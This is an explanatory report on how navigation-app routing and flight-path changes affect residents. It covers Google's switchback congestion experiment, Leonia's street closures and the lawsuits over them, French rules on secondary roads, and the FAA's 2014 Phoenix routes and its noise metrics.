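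In the invented town, drivers would take 30 minutes on days without the shortcut and 25 on days with it, so a switchback would correctly show a gain of 5 minutes. A traffic counter on the residents' street would record a baseline of no through traffic on days without the shortcut and 1,000 cars an hour on days with it. A switchback can therefore measure harm to non-users if their street has a traffic counter.

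### How Google moved the traffic

Google ran a switchback experiment in ten large US cities over six months (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026, *The power of collaboration*). The cities included Seattle, Salt Lake City, Chicago, Los Angeles and Atlanta, according to Roepel (2026, *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*). Nature Cities published the full study as "Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions".

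In each city, Google picked roughly 100 regularly congested road segments. On treatment days, Google Maps added a penalty to these segments when it calculated routes. This diverted drivers away from them when another route had a similar travel time and similar types of road. On the days in between, the app worked as usual. The experiment changed the route of fewer than 2% of observed trips.

The invented town shows why such a penalty can help drivers overall. If the app treated the highway as 2.5 minutes slower than it is, traffic on the street would settle at about 1,167 cars an hour. That is the best number for drivers, but it puts more cars past the houses than ordinary routing does. Google's rule about similar types of road should prevent most such diversions, depending on how loosely Google defines "similar".

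The same tool could also protect residents. Adding a 7.5-minute penalty to the street instead of the highway would hold the street's traffic at 500 cars an hour. That volume is best for drivers and residents together if each car harms residents as much as 20 minutes of delay would harm a driver. Google would have to choose the penalty, and so decide how much weight to give the harm to residents.

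### Faster traffic on the targeted roads and beyond

Google's researchers analysed the results with a hierarchical Bayesian model. A Bayesian analysis produces a range of possible effects with a probability for each, and the true effect is equally likely to be above or below the median. The hierarchical model estimates effects for whole cities and for particular hours together, so each estimate draws on the others. This helps when the data for one city at one hour are too noisy to rely on alone.

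In the simplest version of such a model, the estimate for a city is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (the city's own result) + (1 − w) × (the average for all cities)

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the city's own data are more precise. Suppose traffic sped up by 2% on average but slowed by 2% in one city. The model's estimate for that city would be a 1.6% slowdown if w is 0.9, but a 1.2% speedup if w is 0.2. Six months of data probably make w high for a whole city, but it could be much lower for a single hour. Anyone looking for places where an update did harm should therefore see the raw results too.

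On the targeted segments, the median increase in speed was around 2%, and fuel consumption fell by 0.5% to 1%. Arora and Kreidieh also report results for all affected segments, a much larger set that includes the roads where the app sent the diverted traffic. Speeds there rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. On a half-hour trip entirely on these roads, a 0.35% increase saves about six seconds.

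They estimate that this could save thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city each year, while Roepel gives a figure of about 1,000 tons. Both figures are projections. The speed gains are small, but rerouting so few trips still had a measurable effect on the rest of the traffic.

### Did non-users share the gains?

Arora and Kreidieh write that "both navigation users and non-users share the advantages" of relieving the congested segments. They seem to use "non-users" to mean drivers who do not use the app. The claim is plausible for these drivers because cars on a crowded road all move at about the same speed, so a driver following road signs gains as much as one following Google.

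The average can still be a gain when some roads slow down. If one road speeds up by 1% after losing traffic, and another slows by 0.3% after gaining it, the average is a gain of 0.35%. Arora and Kreidieh say that outlying roads kept up higher speeds even as they took on more cars, but they give no separate figure for the roads that gained traffic. That figure would show whether people who already drove on those roads lost time.

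For residents, the number of cars on a road is a better measure than their speed. Residents gain nothing from cars passing slightly faster, and may find the road harder to cross, but the change in speed is too small to matter much, since 0.35% of 30 miles an hour is about a tenth of a mile an hour. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to a larger number of roads, mostly on the edges of the area, each of which gained a smaller amount.

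Spreading traffic out like this helps drivers because delays grow quickly on a road that is nearly full. But an extra car adds more noise on a quiet road than on a busy one. If speeds and types of vehicle stay the same, doubling the traffic adds about 3 decibels, however quiet the road was to begin with. Moving 100 cars an hour from a highway with 4,000 to a road with 100 therefore makes the second road about 3 decibels louder, which people can just about notice, while the highway gets quieter by an unnoticeable 0.1 decibels or so. Google's diversions were probably much smaller than this on most roads, but total driving time would not reveal the exceptions.

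Arora and Kreidieh give no results for noise, crashes or the number of people living beside the roads that gained traffic, and no breakdown by neighbourhood. The carbon saving benefits people who never drive, but exhaust fumes are a local problem, and in Atlanta some of them presumably moved from homes near the central highway to homes farther out. In an earlier study of scenic and safe routes, Johnson and colleagues compared household incomes in places that gained and lost traffic. Google could do the same, since it has already calculated the change in traffic on each road segment.

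Google could also publish the dates on which the new routing was on. A city with roadside noise monitors, or a police department with crash records, could then compare those days with the others. Although the experiment is over, the same comparison would be possible for any outcome recorded at the time. Noise on most roads probably changed too little to detect, and six months is a short time to count crashes, so these comparisons would mainly help rule out large harms.

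Arora and Kreidieh do not mention informing or consulting the cities or their residents. Their acknowledgements name ten people but no city agency. Google may still have told officials, but residents would have had little chance to object to an experiment they had not heard of. Drivers had more choice because, as Roepel points out, they could still pick a different route. Overdorf and colleagues list experiments that put people outside the company at risk while the company benefits as a common externality. The risk here was small, and the carbon savings would benefit everyone, so asking every household would have been excessive. But Google could easily have told each city's transport department which roads were likely to gain traffic, and the department could have pointed out any school or hospital on them.

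### Effects that outlast the day

A switchback works only if the effects of one period fade before the next begins. When they don't, researchers call the interference across time carryover. Bojinov and colleagues note that in ride-hailing, the effects of higher fares at busy times usually fade within an hour or two. Traffic jams rarely last overnight, so Google's day-long periods were probably long enough to keep jams from carrying over. Because a week has an odd number of days, strictly alternating the two versions each day also tests both on every day of the week within two weeks.

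Drivers' habits last longer. Suppose 200 drivers in the invented town learn the shortcut from the app and keep using it on days when the app no longer suggests it. The average trip on those days then takes 28.4 minutes instead of 30, and the street has 200 cars an hour instead of none. The experiment would show drivers saving 3.4 minutes instead of the true 5, and residents getting 800 extra cars an hour instead of the true 1,000. Carryover would therefore make the experiment understate both the benefit and the harm. Residents' reactions can carry over too. Someone kept awake by traffic on a treatment night is still tired the next day, when the update is off.

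Longer periods reduce carryover but provide less evidence. Researchers often treat everything within one period as a single observation, so six months of daily switching gives about 180 observations per city, while monthly switching would give six. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) gives a test for how long carryover lasts, but the result is only a minimum, because an effect may continue for longer than the test can detect.

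Carryover can even reverse the sign of a measured effect. Pankratev (2026), in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments*, cites an analysis of 890 effects measured over time on a ride-hailing platform, of which 68% switched between positive and negative as the treatment continued. Pankratev, who works at the delivery company DoorDash, also simulated switchbacks with severe carryover. The simplest statistical method produced a significant effect in the wrong direction 11% of the time, and the most precise method did so 38% of the time because it put a smaller margin of error around a biased estimate.

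A switchback experiment misses slow effects almost entirely. If faster highways gradually lead people to drive more, as Metz argues new road capacity does, the extra cars will be there on treatment days and on the days in between. The same goes for cracked road surfaces, illness after years of exhaust fumes, and families who move away because of the noise. Comparing the two kinds of day would show no difference in any of these, even if the update had caused them all.

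### Randomizing areas and releasing in stages

To measure slow effects, a company can randomly choose areas in which to leave the update on for a year or more, and use residents of the other areas as the baseline. But traffic crosses boundaries, which can distort the comparison. Suppose an update moves 100 cars an hour out of one neighbourhood and into the next, which serves as its comparison. The measured reduction would be 200 cars an hour, twice the first neighbourhood's actual reduction, because the second neighbourhood's 100 extra cars would count in the update's favour, even though total traffic had not changed.

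Leaving a wide gap between treated and untreated areas would help, as would using separate cities, but the number of cities is limited. In Pankratev's simulations with ten or fewer areas, intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so only about 82% of the time. Google's ten cities would have been a weak basis for comparing treated cities with untreated ones, which is a good reason to switch the treatment on and off within each city instead. Some designs combine the two approaches by switching several areas at different times. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops one such design but assumes that no effects spread between areas, and leaves that problem for later work.

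Companies already release updates to a few users at first and then to more. Spang and colleagues also suggest checking, at each stage, whether people without the update are better or worse off than before the release began. This is less reliable than a switchback because other things change in the meantime. When the researchers tried before-and-after comparisons on Netflix data from a week with no update, most of their measures showed false effects, probably because people watch differently at weekends. But a staged release can reveal a large harm early. In the invented town, a single traffic counter would have recorded 500 extra cars an hour at the first stage, when the company could still hold back the full release.

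## How towns and French law responded to navigation apps

Residents usually find out about a routing change when their street fills with cars. They can then ask the company for help, correct its map, feed it false data, persuade their town to slow traffic or close streets, or ask parliament for a law.

### Complaints, map corrections and fake traffic jams

Tremuson, a town of fewer than 2,200 people in western France, lies close to an expressway that is often congested. According to its mayor, Yves Orgebin, apps send cars and heavy lorries through the town centre as soon as the expressway slows down, sometimes before it is really congested (AlgorithmWatch, *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets*, 2023). His predecessor commissioned road repairs and traffic-calming measures and threatened to ban heavy lorries. The town hall tried to contact some of the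 app companies, without success.

Rungis, a town of about 5,600 people near Paris, got further. Its wholesale food market, the world's second largest, caused a traffic jam at one crossroads every morning. Volunteers edit Waze's map and assign each road a class, from freeway to ordinary street, which the app uses to calculate routes. The mayor called Christophe Lautier, a volunteer who deals with French authorities on Waze's behalf. Together they found that the map had streets in the wrong classes and didn't account for a new bypass. Six months after they began working together, a town councillor said some residents and shopkeepers saw an improvement and others saw no change.

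A correction like this can help only where the map is wrong. In many towns the map is accurate and the side street is faster. Waze also classifies roads differently from the official French system. Camille Combe, who co-wrote a report on urban congestion, told AlgorithmWatch that Waze can't distinguish a street leading to a school or hospital from any other city street.

Waze organises this kind of cooperation through its Waze for Cities programme. Cities and motorway operators tell Waze about events and roadworks, and receive data such as average speeds, accidents and potholes. Martin Jardillier, the Rungis councillor, thought the programme probably worked better for bigger cities, because a small town can rarely spare even a part-time employee to use it properly. Average speeds also would not prove a complaint like Tremuson's, because they don't show how many drivers the app sent down a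 street.

Residents can also try to feed the app false traffic data. Kulynych and colleagues list a technique from academic research in which one person runs many simulated phones that appear to be stuck in traffic on a street. The app registers a jam and sends drivers elsewhere. Residents need no permission to do this, but data from real phones moving freely down the same street would contradict the fake data, and the company has an incentive to detect the deception. The traffic may also move to the next street, where nobody knows how to fake a jam. Kulynych and colleagues warn that if several groups use such tools against each other, those with the most knowledge and money will probably win.

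### The Leonia street closures

Leonia, New Jersey, is near the George Washington Bridge into New York City. When traffic backed up at the bridge, apps sent drivers through the town's narrow, hilly streets, and some residents could not get out of their driveways. Rojc (2018), in *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets*, summarises the town's plan, which the New York Times reported in December 2017. Police would close 60 streets during the morning and evening rush to everyone except residents and people who worked in the town. The closures would also stop the apps from suggesting most of Leonia's streets as shortcuts.

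The town council adopted the closures on December 4, 2017. The evening closure ran from 4 to 9 p.m., seven days a week. On January 17, 2018, the council set the penalty at $200 or up to 15 days in jail. Residents received tags for their cars, according to News 12 New Jersey's *Judge rules Leonia's local road restriction is invalid*.

The closures soon drew a backlash from local businesses, CBS News reported, and the town planned friendlier signs. Under the original plan, a customer from a neighbouring town could not have used the side streets during closure hours. The version that reached court let in anyone driving to or from a destination in Leonia, but a driver who sees a closure sign and has heard about a $200 fine may still shop elsewhere.

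Residents of neighbouring Englewood complained that Leonia police were stopping them and that traffic on busy nights and weekends made it harder to leave their driveways, The Press Group's *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'* reports. Leonia's residents had made the same complaint about driveways before the closures.

On January 30, Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer from nearby Edgewater who drove through Leonia every day, sued the town. She argued that the town was violating the public's right to travel freely and her own right to use public roads (Brasuell, 2018, *Road Closures and Lawsuits*). In March the state's attorney general told Leonia that the closures were legally invalid, and in June the state's transport department joined the case.

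Judge Peter Bariso struck down the closures on August 30 because Leonia had never obtained state approval for them, not because of any right to travel. New Jersey requires approval for any local traffic rule that affects a state road. Under the state's regulations, this includes any rule that applies at an intersection with a state highway or within 500 feet of one. Leonia had closed every street on the eastern side of Grand Avenue, a state road. The town wanted to keep the closures elsewhere, but Bariso (2018), in *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, replied that too few closures would remain to reduce traffic in the town. He left Rosa's own claims undecided. CBS News reported that he also told the town to take down its signs and notify Waze.

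Leonia then asked Bariso to suspend the ruling while it sought approval. To get the suspension, it had to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Bariso refused in October, writing that residents were "simply required to leave for work or school a few minutes earlier". He concluded that a suspension would harm the many drivers passing through more than a refusal would harm Leonia.

That comparison counts residents only as drivers and leaves out noise, blocked driveways and the danger of crossing the street. But Leonia's lawyers had not claimed any harm in their request, so the judge had little to weigh against the drivers' delay. The state's transport commissioner later acknowledged that the town was also worried about slower police, fire and ambulance responses.

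The council had already passed replacement rules for about 55 streets in September 2018, separating the rules that needed state approval from those the town thought did not. The commissioner rejected them without examining the town's evidence. She relied on a 1955 opinion by the state's attorney general that towns had no power to create "no through" streets. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed her decision in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020), holding that she had to review the evidence and decide whether the rules served "the interest of safety and the expedition of traffic on the public highways".

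The commissioner rejected Leonia's rules again in October 2020. The Appellate Division upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022), ending more than four years of dispute. Leonia had relied on a 1998 traffic report, which could not show the effect of navigation apps twenty years later. It had also failed to supply a required certificate from its engineer. The commissioner said the state's own traffic counts showed that drivers cutting through from the highways were not causing Leonia's rush-hour traffic.

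This last finding deserves some caution. The court did not explain in its opinion how the counts distinguished these drivers from local ones, and the detectors along the I-210 in California could not make that distinction. The judges also considered only whether the commissioner's decision was reasonable, and did not reweigh the traffic evidence themselves.

Even with better evidence, Leonia would have faced a legal test that covers safety and traffic flow but leaves out much of what residents complain about, such as noise that keeps them awake.

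### Which streets a town should slow

Towns can also make a shortcut slower without closing it. Kulynych and colleagues calculated on which streets a town should slow traffic, with measures such as speed bumps, stop signs or traffic lights, so that the route through town takes longer than the highway. An app that recommends the fastest route would then not send drivers through town.

The calculation starts with a map of the town as a network of junctions and road segments, each with a driving time. Drivers leave the highway at point a and return to it at point b, and t* is the driving time between those points on the highway. Kulynych and colleagues assume that Waze sends drivers through town whenever any path there from a to b takes less than t*.

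It is not enough to slow the fastest path, because the app would switch to the next fastest. The town has to slow enough segments that every path takes at least t*. But residents use these segments too, so each has a cost c, for which the researchers use its length. Let μ be 1 for a segment that the town slows and 0 for one that it leaves alone. The problem is then:

minimize the sum of c × μ over all segments, so that every path from a to b takes at least t*

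Mathematicians call this problem shortest-path network interdiction, and ordinary software can solve it for a small town. The best targets tend to be short road segments that many paths share.

Kulynych and colleagues tried this on Leonia and on Lieusaint, a French town near Paris with similar complaints about Waze. They estimated driving times from map data and from Google Maps.

| | Leonia | Lieusaint |
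|---|---|---|
| Junctions in the network | 251 | 645 |
| Road segments | 661 | 1,248 |
| Highway speed at which the app starts using the town | 31 mph | 16 mph |
| The same, if the town can slow segments by 25% | 26 mph | – |
| The same, if the town can slow segments by 75% | 19 mph | 10 mph |

Leonia could therefore keep drivers away during moderate jams, but not during the worst ones, because any open street is faster than a highway where traffic has stopped.

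The measures also slow down the residents they are meant to protect. Kulynych and colleagues calculated the quickest trip between every pair of points in each town, before and after the changes. Slowing road segments by 75% lengthened the average trip much more than milder measures did, and the increase was larger in Lieusaint than in Leonia.

The invented town from earlier sections shows why this drawback is hard to avoid. The town could install speed bumps that add 7.5 minutes to the drive along the street, or the app could add the same 7.5 minutes only in its own calculations, like the penalty described earlier.

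| Measure | Cars through town per hour | Trip on the street (minutes) | Trip on the highway (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 25 | 25 |
| Speed bumps | 500 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Penalty in the app | 500 | 20 | 27.5 |
| Street closed to through traffic | 0 | 15 | 30 |

Both the speed bumps and the penalty halve the through traffic. But a resident who drives the length of the street takes 20 minutes with the penalty and 27.5 minutes with the bumps, which is longer than when the street was full of commuters. The bumps also slow drivers at midnight, when there is no through traffic to deter.

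Cheaper measures, such as new speed limit signs, may not work at all. Matthieu Casanova, who has edited Waze's map since 2010, told AlgorithmWatch that the app calculates times without using legal speed limits. This suggests that a new sign affects routes only if it makes people drive more slowly. Lautier expected the app to register the change eventually if measured speeds fell.

Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that their method may push traffic into other towns, because it covers one town at a time. The complaints from Englewood suggest this risk is real. The sociologist Antoine Courmont told AlgorithmWatch that some French towns hesitate to change their traffic plans too drastically because of the effect on their neighbours. A regional authority could run the calculation for several towns at once and require every path through any of them to take at least t*. This would keep more drivers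 on the highway but would require slowing more streets.

### France's rules for secondary roads

The penalty in the table burdens residents less than speed bumps do, but only the app company can apply it. France has tried to make companies do something similar.

In August 2018 the deputy Caroline Janvier, in *Effets collatéraux du développement de Waze sur le réseau secondaire*, asked the government what it would do about quiet neighbourhoods that Waze had filled with cars. The government defended the apps because they warn drivers of hazards and their users' reports help police and road managers reach incidents sooner. It acknowledged that drivers avoiding an incident sometimes disturb residents. A 2015 EU regulation already required traffic information services to take account of official traffic plans, but the plans were not available in a form that software could read.

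A law of August 22, 2021, added article L. 1115-8-1 to the French Transport Code. As the transport minister later summarised it, the article forbids navigation services from promoting the mass use of secondary roads to relieve roads built for heavy traffic. It also requires them to show restrictions in low-emission zones, rank suggested routes by environmental impact and respect restrictions on lorries.

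Decree 2022-1119 of August 3, 2022, explains how the rule on secondary roads works:

- The local authority in charge of traffic can classify a road as secondary if it is not meant for heavy through traffic. If the area has a mobility plan, the classification has to fit within it.
- These roads go into BD TOPO, a national map database run by the mapping agency IGN.
- Navigation services have to take the database into account continuously and try to suggest routes that avoid mass use of the listed roads.
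- The duty does not apply during certain events on the main network, namely closures, accidents, roadworks, temporary traffic management and bad weather.

These exceptions do not include ordinary rush-hour jams, so the rule applies when residents need it most. With the database, a town like Tremuson also does not have to contact each company separately. The Connexion's *Why GPS apps will not always suggest the fastest route in France* lists Google Maps, Apple's maps and Waze among the affected apps.

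The duty is weak because a service only has to try. Proving that an app has caused mass use of a road is also difficult, since only the company knows how many drivers it sent there.

In *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation* (May 2023), the deputy Dominique Potier told the government that local officials were still seeing too many problems, especially from lorries on secondary roads. He said apps still sent drivers along the shortest or fastest route, including past schools and hospitals and through narrow streets. He asked how the government would enforce the decree.

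The minister replied in October by describing the rules, but mentioned no fines or inspections. IGN was still planning the portal where towns would enter their roads, and DiaLog, a second database for lorry restrictions, was still in development. DiaLog was supposed to show authorities which of their restrictions the navigation services had adopted, so they could report omissions. Potier's complaint is good evidence that the nuisance continued, but not that the apps were ignoring the list of secondary roads, since many towns may not yet have been able to add to it.

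Testing compliance would be fairly easy once towns had entered their roads. A researcher could request thousands of rush-hour routes from each app, compare them with BD TOPO and count those that used a secondary road while the main road was open. Johnson and colleagues audited Google Maps and MapQuest in much the same way in their study of scenic routes. The researcher would need to use routes from ordinary jams and exclude those affected by accidents or roadworks.

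France notified the EU in April 2026 of a draft decree under which its transport regulator would monitor road data. The draft, the French Ministry of Spatial Planning and Decentralisation's *Decree on the arrangements for implementing Article L.1513-3 of the Transport Code*, would also require navigation services to file a yearly declaration that they meet their duties to share data and keep it up to date. The regulator would not check the routes that the apps suggest.

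### Access to trip data, and the companies that may escape it

A separate rule lets local transport authorities request data from navigation services. The French government's *Decree No 2025-1224* (December 15, 2025) covers the position, direction, speed and time recorded during each trip, with a number identifying the route and the means of transport. The service has to anonymize the records irreversibly before sharing them, and can ask the authority to pay for this.

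Full records of this kind would show which cars passed through a neighbourhood without stopping, which road counters can't do. But anonymization might remove that detail. A trip that starts at someone's home can identify that person, and one way to prevent this is to cut off the beginning and end of each trip, which makes it hard to tell a resident's trip from a commuter's. The listed data also don't include the route the app recommended, so an authority could see where people drove but not whether the app sent them there.

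The decree lets authorities request only the data they need for two aims set out in the Transport Code. These are to promote alternatives to driving alone, particularly in low-emission zones, and to evaluate efforts to move people out of cars, such as park-and-ride sites. Documenting cut-through traffic is not one of these aims, so an authority that wanted data for that purpose would have to connect its request to one of them.

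The decree also applies only to services established in France or outside the EU. The first draft, which France sent to the European Commission in November 2024, had no such limit. The Commission issued a detailed opinion on February 17, 2025. In its reply, included in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission* (2025), France said that it would narrow the scope in light of the opinion and that the revised draft complied with the EU's directive on electronic commerce. The Commission accepted this in May in a second *Communication from the Commission* (2025), provided that France made the change.

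Under the directive's country-of-origin principle, an online service normally has to follow only the law of the member state where it is established. Without this principle, a company could face 27 different sets of rules. The principle exempts a company established in Ireland from sharing its trip data, but a French start-up and an American company with no base in the EU still have to share theirs.

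Whether the decree exempts Google Maps, Waze and Apple's maps depends on which company provides each service in France and where that company is established. Google Ireland brought a court challenge over Google Shopping, according to MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (2026), so it acts for at least one other Google service in Europe. The decree does not apply to Google Maps and Waze if Google Ireland also provides them, or to Apple's maps if an Irish company provides them. French authorities would then have no right under the decree to data from the apps that most French drivers use.

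A June 2026 ruling by the EU's highest court still allows France to regulate driving apps from other EU countries, but only under narrow conditions. One of the two cases concerned the driving app Coyote System and a French law that stops such apps from passing on users' reports of certain roadside police checks. SCL's *CJEU clarifies limits of platform neutrality and cross-border regulation* (2026) explains that a country can impose its own rules on a service established elsewhere in the EU for reasons such as public policy or public security, provided the rules are proportionate. Except in urgent cases, the country must first ask the service's home state to act, and notify both that state and the Commission.

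To use this route against an app established in Ireland, France would have to argue that keeping streets safe or quiet is a strong enough reason. The 2022 rule on secondary roads may face the same obstacle, since the principle covers nearly all requirements for running an online service. An EU-wide rule would avoid this obstacle because it would bind every provider established in the EU.

### Public roads and legal shortcuts

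Defenders of the apps can point out that everyone pays for public roads and that the suggested routes are legal. Courmont told AlgorithmWatch that the companies do "nothing illegal" and have only spread an old habit of taking shortcuts. Rosa, who did not need an app to find her way through Leonia, had to cross the town to get home. Without the side streets, she was stuck in traffic for the bridge.

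This is a strong argument against what Leonia did. The town gave access to public streets according to where people lived, while its own residents presumably kept driving through Englewood. If every town near the bridge had done the same, each would have had quiet side streets, but their residents would have been stuck on the main roads whenever they left town. The state's lawyers warned Bariso that traffic problems would follow if other towns copied Leonia.

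The argument is weaker against the French rule, which closes no roads. Rosa and anyone else who knew the way could still drive through a French town whose streets were all on the secondary list. The rule only limits what a company recommends to thousands of people at once, and the right to use a road does not include a right to have an app suggest it.

But in the invented town, the penalty that halves traffic on the street also adds 2.5 minutes to the trip for the 3,500 drivers an hour who stay on the highway. Most of them would never know there had been a faster route, so they would be in no better position to object than the residents were before. A company could at least tell its users when it is leaving out a faster route, and why.

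## Flight-path redesign and noise in Phoenix and Queens

A US government agency that moves aircraft has to consider the people underneath, whereas a navigation company can send cars down a new street without first studying the effects. In 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, modelled the noise from new flight paths over Phoenix, Arizona. The model predicted a marked increase in two areas, but the FAA introduced the routes without telling the people who lived there.

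### Why satellite navigation concentrates noise

Controllers used to guide planes mainly by radar and radio. Planes leaving the same runway turned at slightly different points, so their tracks fanned out over a wide area. With satellite navigation, each plane's computer follows a programmed line, so successive planes fly almost exactly the same path. That path can be more direct, which saves fuel and time. *The Trade-Off between Optimizing Flight Patterns and Human Health* (Zafari, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) lists less pollution, shorter flights, lower costs and fewer accidents among the potential benefits of NextGen, the US programme behind this change.

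Suppose 200 planes a day leave an airport over four neighbourhoods of equal size, 50 over each. A satellite route then puts all 200 over one neighbourhood. That neighbourhood now has four times as many planes as before, while the other three become quiet. Each flight burns less fuel and is no louder, so per-flight figures show only an improvement.

### The Phoenix routes of September 2014

For years the FAA sent planes at Phoenix Sky Harbor airport over industrial areas and farmland to spare residents the noise. The city relied on those paths in its zoning and spent hundreds of millions of dollars buying or soundproofing the worst-affected homes. *City of Phoenix, Arizona v. Michael P. Huerta and Federal Aviation Administration* (2017), the federal appeals court ruling from the D.C. Circuit on the dispute that followed, describes how this arrangement ended.

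In 2012 Congress told the FAA to modernize air traffic control. One of the new Phoenix routes passed over parks and historic neighbourhoods and would quadruple the air traffic above them. Jets made up 85% of the increase, where only propeller planes had flown before.

The FAA discussed the environmental effects mainly with one junior employee of the city's aviation department, who warned that he had neither the expertise nor the authority to speak for the city on them. It did not show the plans to elected officials or to the people in charge of the affected parks and historic districts.

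Using its noise model, the FAA predicted that noise in two areas, with 25 historic properties and 19 parks between them, would increase enough to be "potentially controversial". It still classed the increase as not significant and applied a categorical exclusion, an exemption from further environmental review for types of action that normally do little harm. Arizona's historic preservation officer accepted the FAA's prediction that the noise would not disrupt a conversation at three feet. He later said that he had deferred to the agency's technical expertise, and that the effect was far worse than he had been led to believe.

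Airport managers received the FAA's environmental conclusions the day before the routes took effect. They asked for a delay so the public could hear about the change, but the FAA refused. The routes began on September 18, 2014, and within two weeks the airport had received more noise complaints than in the whole previous year. Residents reported rattling windows and broken sleep. In December the FAA's regional administrator admitted to the city council that "we didn't anticipate this being as significant an impact".

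The FAA knew how many extra planes would fly over these neighbourhoods and had a forecast of the noise. It had no idea how residents would react, but it could have asked them.

### How a 24-hour average hides separate flights

The FAA measures noise around airports by the day-night average sound level (DNL), which averages the sound energy of all flights over 24 hours after adding 10 decibels to each flight between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Adding 10 decibels multiplies the sound energy by ten, so a night flight counts as much as ten identical daytime flights. People hear a 10-decibel increase as only about twice as loud.

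In the invented example, suppose each plane makes 70 decibels of noise for 20 seconds, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner, and all planes fly between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. A day has 86,400 seconds, so for N flights:

DNL = 70 + 10 × log₁₀(20N / 86,400)

| Flights a day | Time between planes | DNL (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18 minutes | 50.6 |
| 200 | 4.5 minutes | 56.7 |
| 1,366 | 40 seconds | 65.0 |

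With 200 flights a day, residents talking outdoors have to pause every few minutes, all day. Yet the DNL is lower than the noise level of any single plane, and it would be the same if only one plane flew over each day, making 93 decibels of noise for 20 seconds.

Under current rules from the FAA (2025), a noise increase is significant only if it is at least 1.5 decibels and leaves the DNL at 65 or more. The fourth neighbourhood's increase of 6 decibels does not qualify. If the FAA does a full noise analysis, it must report increases of at least 5 decibels where the DNL is between 45 and 60, but these do not count as significant. The same difference between noticeable and significant increases seems to explain the FAA's conclusion in Phoenix.

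The FAA does not require ground-level noise measurements for these studies and instructs its staff not to use them to calibrate the model. Staff may report other measures alongside the DNL. A count of flights above a certain loudness would have shown the people of Phoenix much more clearly what to expect.

Congress has also exempted satellite-guided routes that measurably reduce fuel use, carbon dioxide and noise "on a per flight basis". If each plane in the example became one decibel quieter, the route could qualify even though the fourth neighbourhood would be about 5 decibels louder overall. FAA staff would still have to check for extraordinary circumstances, including effects on noise-sensitive areas.

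### Why the court set the routes aside

In the summer of 2015, Phoenix and a historic neighbourhood association asked the court to review the decision. They filed more than six months after the legal deadline, which was 60 days from the date the routes took effect. Two of the three judges excused the delay because the FAA had repeatedly suggested that it might fix the problem. They reasoned that otherwise an agency could make promises until the deadline passed and then object that the lawsuit was late. The third judge, David Sentelle, would have dismissed the case as late and gave no opinion on the other issues.

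The majority ruled for the city and the neighbourhoods on every claim it decided. It held that the FAA should have asked the city who represented it instead of relying on junior staff. The FAA also could not reasonably conclude that the routes were unlikely to be controversial when it had told neither residents nor community leaders about them. In Boston, Charlotte, Atlanta and Northern California, the FAA had treated an increase of 5 decibels in areas with a DNL of 45 to 60 as likely to be highly controversial, but it never explained why Phoenix was different. The judges also rejected the FAA's assumption that historic neighbourhoods could not be quiet places because they were in a city.

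Before the lawsuit, the city proposed returning to the old routes while keeping satellite navigation. It estimated that this would cost airlines $700,000 a year in extra fuel, and that the new routes exposed 40,000 more residents to noise loud enough to disrupt speech. If both figures are right, the old routes would have cost airlines $17.50 a year for each of these residents. The figures come from one side of the dispute, but the fuel cost could be several times higher and still be small per person. The FAA did not address the proposal in its reply, and its working group on the routes did not have a goal of reducing noise.

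### What changed in Phoenix afterwards

The two sides settled the details in November 2017. In the FAA's *Memorandum Regarding Implementation of the Court Order* (2018), the agency agreed to return westbound departures to near their old tracks, compare the noise and hold at least three public meetings. Each side paid its own legal costs. When the D.C. Circuit reissued its opinion in February 2018, its order covered only departure routes.

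The first replacement routes began on March 29, 2018, and the rest on May 24, according to KJZZ (2018), a Phoenix radio station. Some residents had lived under the paths being replaced for more than three and a half years. The FAA (2018) again used a categorical exclusion, a short form of review, but this time it had agreed to consult the public and officials chosen by the city.

People east of the airport got much less relief. Residents of neighbouring Scottsdale had also complained of far more air traffic since 2014 (City of Scottsdale, 2019), but the agreement required changes only to the western departures. The FAA invited comments from the whole region and then decided in January 2020 to leave the eastbound routes alone, according to the campaign group SCANA's *The FAA Says No!* (2020), and Scottsdale sued.

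The FAA is now planning more satellite-guided routes for Phoenix, this time with an environmental assessment. Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport's *FAA Flight Path Study* describes public workshops and an interactive noise map available to residents two weeks before the workshops. In 2014 the FAA refused even a short delay. In July 2026 it postponed the new routes until June 2027 after "substantial feedback", according to KJZZ's *FAA delays Phoenix flight path changes after 'substantial feedback'* (2026).

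### The 2021 survey of annoyance

The FAA's 65-decibel threshold rests on the Schultz curve, which relates transport noise to the share of people who are highly annoyed by it. Researchers built the curve from surveys available in the 1970s and last re-examined it in depth in 1992. The FAA's *Neighborhood Environmental Survey*, published in January 2021, tested whether the curve still held for aircraft noise.

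Starting in October 2015, researchers sent questionnaires to 40,000 households around 20 airports chosen to represent the country and received 10,328 replies. The form listed aircraft noise as one of 13 possible nuisances, so people did not know the survey was about airports. The researchers counted the top two answers on a five-point scale as "highly annoyed" and calculated each home's DNL from flight records.

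Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA Releases Long Awaited Study on Noise Annoyance* (2021) reports that between 60.1% and 70.9% of people were highly annoyed at a DNL of 65, compared with 12.3% on the older curve. At a DNL of 60, the share was between 43.8% and 53.7%, compared with 6.5%. FAA slides show that about 20% were highly annoyed even at a DNL of 50.

Only about a quarter of households replied, and annoyed people may have been more willing to, though the disguised question should have limited this bias. The older curve also combined different kinds of transport noise. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fivefold difference. The FAA has nevertheless kept the threshold at 65, and AAAE, an airport managers' association, concluded in its *Regulatory Alert* that the agency's 2025 rules did not meaningfully change how it evaluates noise.

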